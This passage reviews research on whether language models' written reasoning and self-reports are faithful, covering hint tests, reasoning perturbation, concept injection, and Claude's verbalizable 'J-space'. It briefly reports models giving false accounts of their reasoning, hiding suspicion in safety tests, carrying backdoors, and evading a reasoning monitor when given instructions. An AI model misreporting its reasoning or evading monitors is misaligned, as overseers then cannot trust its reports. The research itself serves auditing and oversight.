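Many researchers think these tests make written reasoning look less informative than it is. A hint such as "the answer is B" is so easy to use that a model doesn't need to write about it. But a language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can take in a row before it has to write something down. On harder tasks that exceed this limit, it must write intermediate results and read them back, so the text is part of the computation.

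Experiments from 2025 support this reply. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gave models hints that took several steps to decode. When the models used these hints, their reasoning nearly always revealed it. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind made misbehaviour difficult enough to require written reasoning. Their models struggled to hide the misbehaviour from a monitor that read this reasoning, unless they had substantial help, such as detailed instructions on how to evade the monitor.

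Chen and colleagues found that models acknowledged hints less often on a harder set of questions. This doesn't contradict the point above, which depends on whether the model needs written steps to get from its prompt to its answer, not on how hard the question is. When a hint simply gives the answer, the model doesn't need those steps, even on a hard question.

Researchers can test whether a model depends on its written reasoning by altering that reasoning. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut a model's reasoning short or inserted a mistake, then let the model continue. If the final answer stays the same, the model probably didn't depend on the text. The answers changed often on some tasks and hardly at all on others.

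Even reasoning that a model depends on can misrepresent where a step came from. For example, Claude multiplied its supposed cosine of 0.8 by 5 to get 4, but it had obtained the 0.8 from the user's 4. Replacing 0.8 with another number would probably have changed the answer, in which case the reasoning would have passed Lanham's test while giving a false account of how Claude arrived at the cosine. A monitor can therefore be fairly confident that the model used a necessary step, but has to check separately whether the stated grounds for that step are real.

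Which tasks need written steps also depends on the model. On most of the tasks Lanham and colleagues studied, larger models' answers depended less on their reasoning. A more capable model may need only a single pass for a problem that another model has to work through in writing. Any steps the more capable model writes could then be as unreliable as Claude's account of carrying the one.

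## When can a model report its own internal states and learned habits?

Claude's false account of carrying the one could have come from any arithmetic textbook. To test whether a model can describe itself, researchers need to ask about something no textbook covers. One way is to train a new habit into the model without describing the habit, then ask the model about it.

### Habits that nobody described

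In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on multiple-choice questions about money in which the training answer was always the riskier option. The examples never described this pattern. When asked about its attitude to risk, the model used words such as "bold", whereas a model trained on the safer options used words such as "cautious". Another model, trained to write code with security holes, wrote "The code I write is insecure." Betley and colleagues call this ability to describe learned habits behavioural self-awareness. They also trained models with a backdoor, a habit that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. These models could sometimes report that they had a backdoor, but by default they couldn't name the trigger.

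A model trained on risky choices may call itself "bold" without being able to report its learned habits. The training might make it write like a gambler in general, including when it describes itself. Dillon Plunkett and colleagues (2025) therefore used habits that no stereotype predicts. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose between items such as flats or loans on behalf of fictitious characters. Each character had randomly drawn weights for five attributes, and the training data included only the resulting choices. The models could then report the weights with some accuracy.

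Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with the open Qwen3 models and 100 characters. A character's score for an item is

Σ pᵢ · (xᵢ − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ),

where pᵢ is the weight of attribute i, xᵢ is the item's value, and minᵢ and maxᵢ are the ends of the attribute's range. Suppose a character choosing a washing machine gives noise a weight of −80 and capacity a weight of 40. Machine A is halfway up the range for noise and 90% up the range for capacity, so it scores −40 + 36 = −4. Machine B, at 20% and 50%, scores −16 + 20 = 4, and the character chooses B.

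After training, the researchers worked out each character's weights from the model's choices. They asked the model to state the weights in separate conversations, so that it couldn't infer them from its earlier answers. Early in the 32-billion-parameter model's training, its choices correlated with the intended weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. Later in training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although none of the training examples involved reporting the weights. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models learned the choices about equally well, but their reports ended up negatively correlated with their choices. A model can therefore have a habit for some time, or permanently, without being able to report it.

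The improvement seems to depend on where the network stores the preferences. Atkinson and colleagues removed the newly trained weights layer by layer and found that the preferences were stored five or six layers earlier in the later version of the model. A 14-billion-parameter model that gave poor reports gave much better ones when the researchers trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers. Their explanation is that the model's existing machinery for putting things into words can use the preferences only if they appear early enough in the network.

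They also estimated how much each part of the trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting. In 32 models with accurate reports, the similarity between the two patterns of contribution averaged 0.34, compared with 0.08 in 32 models that chose equally well but reported badly. This resembles Davies's test for tacit knowledge, because accurate reports and the choices they describe seem to share a cause. But that cause needn't involve the model observing itself. Plunkett and colleagues accept that their models may have reported stored knowledge, much as someone can state a friend's taste in washing machines.

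### Predicting one's own answers

If a model has special access to itself, it should predict its own behaviour better than an equally well-informed outsider does. To test this, Felix Binder and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about what they would do, such as whether their reply to a certain prompt would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They also trained other models to predict the same behaviour from the same data. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. The advantage disappeared on more complex tasks.

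But GPT-4o differs from Llama in many ways, and a model more like Llama might have predicted it better. In 2025 Siyuan Song and colleagues compared 21 open models to check this possibility. In one test, they asked each model which of two sentences was more grammatical and compared its answers with the probabilities that it and the other models gave to the sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a very similar model. Similarity between models can explain much of what looks like privileged access.

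Even if a model is better placed than others to predict its own behavior, that wouldn't show that it observes its own states. A model could predict whether its answer will start with a vowel by working out the answer and looking at the first letter. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that their results fit this kind of simulation.

### Injecting a concept

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) changed a model's activations and tested whether it could detect the change. To find a vector for "bread", he recorded the activation just before Claude answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activation for the same prompt with other words. In a two-dimensional example, if these are (3, 1) and (1, 1), the concept vector is (2, 0). Injecting it at strength 2 adds (4, 0) to the activations at one layer. This is ordinary steering, used here to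 study what the model reports about the change.

The prompt explained that a researcher might inject a thought into the model's activations and asked whether the model detected one. The injection began just before the question and continued throughout the reply. Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the reply was coherent, said there was an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and identified the concept correctly. At the best injection strength and the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials with 50 randomly selected words. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the standard Claude models claimed to detect one, though some versions trained to avoid refusals often did. Zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%.

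The failures varied with the strength of the injection. Weak injections usually went undetected. Strong ones took over the reply. For example, injecting "vegetables" produced a remark that fruits and vegetables "are good for me". Sometimes Claude denied detecting anything and then mentioned the ocean, the injected concept.

Lindsey sets four conditions for counting a report as introspective:

- **Accuracy.** The description must be true.
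- **Grounding.** It must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would produce a different description. A model trained to call itself a transformer is right about that but may not have consulted anything inside itself.
- **Internality.** The model must not infer the state from its own earlier output, as it could if it had already written three sentences about bread.
- **Metacognitive representation.** The model must register that it is in the state, not just express it. If an injection makes "love" the likeliest next word, a model that has already written "I am thinking about" will complete the sentence correctly without having registered anything.

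The question about detecting a thought is meant to test the last condition, because a tendency to write "bread" doesn't by itself produce a "yes". Injections didn't make Claude say "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose answer was no. Claude also still detected 18% of injections when the prompt allowed it to talk about any concept after answering "no", which is evidence against the possibility that it said "yes" only so that it could mention bread. Lindsey accepts that this evidence is indirect and that he hasn't shown a metacognitive representation inside the model.

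Another of his experiments shows that a report can be both grounded and false. He put the word "bread" into Claude's reply where it made no sense, then asked whether Claude had meant to write it. Claude called it an accident. But when he also injected "bread" into the activations from before that word, Claude said it had meant to write it. The answer depended on an earlier internal state, as grounding requires, but Claude had never chosen the word. The people who gave reasons for choosing a photograph they hadn't chosen made a similar mistake.

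### Results on open models

Attempts to repeat the detection result on open models have had very different success rates, partly because the results depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model only while it processed the first exchange of a conversation. They removed the injection before asking about it, so the model had to rely on what remained stored from the earlier text. With a plain question, the probability of "yes" was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. When they added a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states, these figures rose to 39.9% and 0.8%.

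The logit lens revealed much of the signal that the plain question had missed. In some conditions, the probability of "yes" after an injection approached 100% in layers 58 to 62 of 64, then dropped sharply in the last few layers. The model could also often identify which of nine concepts the researchers had injected. In its best condition, it was right 99.9% of the time for "programming" but never for "cats" or "bread".

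Other results make the 39.9% harder to interpret. The explanatory document reduced Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. In Qwen, injections also shifted answers to unrelated questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points. In several conditions, these answers shifted more than answers about injections did. Part of the effect may therefore be a general change in how the model answers when it is unsure.

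In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) found no ability to report changes to their own activations in eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. He altered a model's activations in some runs but not others, then asked whether anything had changed. Across 11,216 pairs of runs, the reports had an AUROC of 0.5007, no better than guessing. Yet in the two models he probed, a linear probe detected the intervention from the activations with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy. A model he had specially trained to report such changes scored close to 1, which shows that the test could detect the ability when it was present.

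These results may be compatible, since the Qwen model also gave almost no sign of detection when asked plainly. One of Ferrara's models always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but it stated lower confidence after an intervention (AUROC 0.647). A model that fails to report an internal state may therefore still have the information, and something else it writes may even reflect it.

### Monitoring itself or noticing something odd?

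In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) question whether these successes show introspection. They require that a report depend on internal states in ways that the input alone doesn't reveal (privileged access). They also require that the model represent something *about* its own states, such as "this thought was put there", and not just compute with them (second-order computation).

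Some earlier studies do not establish that models have privileged access to their internal states. Li Ji-An and colleagues (2025) labelled sentences according to a model's own activations and found that the model could learn to predict the labels of new sentences. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers given only the input embeddings did as well or better. When they based the labels on an arbitrary direction in the activations, unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the more common label.

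Concept injection passes this test, since the text is the same with and without an injection. But it makes "somebody changed my activations" and "something here is unusual" true in exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues therefore added a condition in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept and left its activations alone. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had roughly reproduced Lindsey's result, often called this an injection. The models still couldn't tell the two cases apart when they could choose "manipulated through the text" as a third answer.

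This shows that the models can't reliably identify where an unusual state came from, but they may still monitor the state itself. A prompt about being obsessed with bread presumably makes "bread" prominent in the activations, so even a model that monitored its states perfectly might report an unusual thought about bread in both cases. Singh and colleagues accept this, and add that the opposite result wouldn't have proved monitoring either. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the numbers got too large could detect injections without representing anything about itself.

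The dispute therefore depends on what happens inside the model. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave models a prompt with ten labelled words and injected a concept at one of them or at none. The model had to give the label or answer "none", and only its first token counted. On average, Qwen3-4B named the correct position in 54% of injected runs, LLaMA-3.1-8B in 44% and Gemma-3-12B in 66%, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions. These figures come from concepts, layers and injection strengths chosen because they worked well. The models also gave false alarms; with one set of shuffled labels, LLaMA answered "none" in only 13% of runs without an injection.

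Zou and colleagues then patched attention heads to find out how the model produces its answer. A group of 32 "gate" heads in the middle layers affects whether the model names any position. One or two "router" heads in a later layer help select which one. When the researchers took the gate heads' outputs from an injection at one word and the router heads' outputs from an injection at another, the answer usually matched the position of the router heads' injection. Restoring the gate heads' normal outputs suppressed the report even when the router heads supplied a position. Macar and colleagues (2026) had earlier found a related arrangement in which signs of an injection suppress features that otherwise produce the answer "no".

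This work answers part of the objection by showing that the models can locate a disturbance as well as detect it. Their accuracy was below chance when the researchers injected random vectors of the same size, so the size of the disturbance isn't enough to explain the result. The models also didn't do well when the researchers replaced the labelled word with the concept's name and injected nothing, so the effect doesn't come simply from reading an out-of-place word.

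It doesn't establish second-order computation, though. The gate and router heads might work like a hotel's fire panel, which can show which room has smoke in it because each detector has its own wire. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internal change *is* introspective if the report is grounded, internal and more than a direct translation of the change into words. This definition is reasonable but weaker than the one Singh and colleagues use. Researchers could test whether a model meets the stronger definition by mixing injections with conspicuous changes to the text, training or prompting the model to name the kind of change, and looking for a component that carries only this distinction.

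Grounding may be enough for an auditor, who wants the model's report to change when its internal state changes, whether or not the model represents that state as its own.

### Words a model is ready to say

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues looked for internal states that Claude is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. Their method, the Jacobian lens, improves on the logit lens, which skips the model's later layers, by first estimating how those layers would change the activation.

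A Jacobian is a table that shows how much each number in one list changes when each number in another changes slightly. For each layer, the researchers compute

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t),

where h(t) is the layer's activation at position t and h_final(t′) is the final activation at the same position or a later one. They average over positions and over 1,000 varied prompts. The averaging matters because a state might lead to the word "Paris" in one odd context only, while the lens is meant to find states that tend to lead to it in general. The readout is then

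softmax(U · norm(Jh)),

where U is the same table as in the logit lens, and norm rescales the activation.

Suppose the rows for "Paris" and "Berlin" are (1, 1) and (1, −1), and a middle layer has the activation h = (1, −2). The logit lens scores "Paris" −1 and "Berlin" 3. But if later layers usually reverse the sign of the second number, then Jh = (1, 2) and, without the rescaling, "Paris" scores 3 and "Berlin" −1.

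Each word therefore has its own direction at each layer. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the activations that can be built from a few of these directions. At any position, about 25 directions are active, and they account for at most 10% of the variation in the activations. To test whether the J-space affects reports, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. Replacing the "soccer" direction with the "rugby" direction made it answer "Rugby". They also split ordinary concept vectors, like Lindsey's, into the part inside the J-space, which held 6% to 7% of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping the J-space part brought the new word into Claude's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder. The 5% fell to zero when the researchers stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space.

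The method selects directions by their effect on words, so their link with reports is partly built in. Silent reasoning also depends on these directions, which is more surprising. When Claude completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider", and replacing "spider" with "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. In 50 questions with a hidden step like this, such a swap produced the matching answer 70% of the time.

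Other uses of the same information don't depend on the J-space. In one test, Claude read a Spanish passage, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space:

| Task | Normal result | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Say whether the passage switches language (it contains a French sentence) | Yes | Yes |
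| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |

Results were similar for eight passages. Claude must use information about the language to continue in Spanish, but it doesn't get that information from the representation it uses for its reports.

Information about line length isn't in the J-space until a task requires it. When Claude continues a text with lines of fixed width, it breaks the line in about the right place, but the lens shows no numbers. When Claude is asked how long the line is, it answers "46", and numbers appear in the lens while it reads the text. Replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties changes the answer to "65" but doesn't move the line break.

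Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed the J-space more broadly by removing its ten most active directions at every position across a range of layers, except those for words Claude was about to write. Claude's performance hardly dropped on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification, judgements of grammar and finding an answer in a text. On translation, summaries, analogies, sonnets and questions with an unstated intermediate step, it fell well below that of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Performance on mathematics problems dropped much less if Claude could write out its working, which fits the earlier evidence that written steps can replace internal ones.

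The researchers describe the division as one between automatic and flexible processing. Task format may also contribute, because most of the tasks on which performance held up only require choosing an option or copying a phrase. Performance fell on trivia questions that needed a written answer, but not on multiple-choice questions about facts. The Spanish passages are better evidence for the division, since there the swap changed one piece of information and left the rest unchanged.

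### A comparison with the human mind

The paper's idea of a workspace comes from neuroscience. In global workspace theory, the brain consists of many specialised processors that work unconsciously, and information becomes conscious when a shared workspace makes it available to all of them. Anthropic invited two of the theory's main developers to comment, and their response appears in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

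Dehaene and Naccache call the finding a landmark. They distinguish global availability, which they think the J-space has, from self-monitoring, for which they see only preliminary signs, such as the word "damn" appearing in the lens after Claude fails to suppress a thought. They also note differences from people. Human working memory holds three or four items, while the J-space holds about 25, although later analyses suggested that the 25 directions express only about six distinct ideas. Claude has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations, and within a single pass its later layers don't feed back into earlier ones as brain areas do.

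They expect the question of whether Claude has experiences to dissolve once the mechanisms are clear. Patrick Butlin and colleagues, commenting in the same document, remain very uncertain about that question and have doubts about whether the J-space is a full workspace. But a model could report a state accurately without experiencing anything, so what it can report doesn't depend on whether it has experiences.

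Dehaene and Naccache point out that human introspection is largely limited to slow, step-by-step thought, and suspect a similar limit in Claude. When Claude Opus 4.5 works out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens shows 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers, so the model might be able to report 21 as an intermediate result. But it may not be able to report how it added 4 and 17, because the features that do the addition needn't appear in the J-space. Nisbett and Wilson and their critics agreed that people have much the same limit.

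The limit on what a model can report can shift, because a question can make information such as the length of a line reportable, and training can do the same for a preference. But a skill may involve patterns that no question makes reportable. The lens may also miss reportable states, because it names only concepts that have a single token of their own. A model may also leave something it could report out of its answer. In some safety tests, words such as "fake" appeared in the lens although Claude's answer didn't mention any suspicion.

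### Checking a self-report

Suppose a company's purchasing assistant, a language model, reports giving delivery time twice as much weight as price. The company can offer it pairs of suppliers that differ in both, work out the weights from its choices and compare them with the report. Even if they match, the report may still be a guess, since many buyers value fast delivery. Atkinson and colleagues found that most of their models gave better-than-chance reports even before training, presumably because common sense shaped both the choices and the reports. A stricter test is to have a nearly identical model, such as the version from before the assistant's last round of training, predict the weights from the same information.

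The company can also train copies of the assistant to have different preferences and ask them the same question. If a copy trained to prefer low prices still reports that it favours fast delivery, its report doesn't depend on its preference. The company should also vary the wording of the question, because wording changed the results for Qwen and Llama so much.

A claim about a passing internal state needs further controls. Testers have to include runs in which they change nothing, to catch a model that always reports a change. Random changes to the activations that are equally disruptive show whether the model reports the particular state or only the disruption, and changes to the prompt show whether it can distinguish its input from its activations. The model also has to outscore an observer who sees only the visible text. Taking the model's answer from its first token prevents it from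 using clues in its own reply.

If the model fails the test, the testers should check that a probe can find the state and that a model trained to report it passes the same test, as Ferrara did. Otherwise, the failure may mean that the model can't report the state, that the state never occurred, or that the test couldn't have detected success.

Some of a model's claims about itself concern behaviour too rare to observe, so nobody can compare them with what the model does. It could help to measure how similar the parts of the network that produce a choice are to the parts that produce the report, because this doesn't require knowing whether the report is true. So far, this measure has separated accurate from inaccurate reporters only on average, in models trained on one kind of choice. A company that measured a similarity of 0.2 in its assistant couldn't yet tell from that score whether the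 assistant's reports were accurate.
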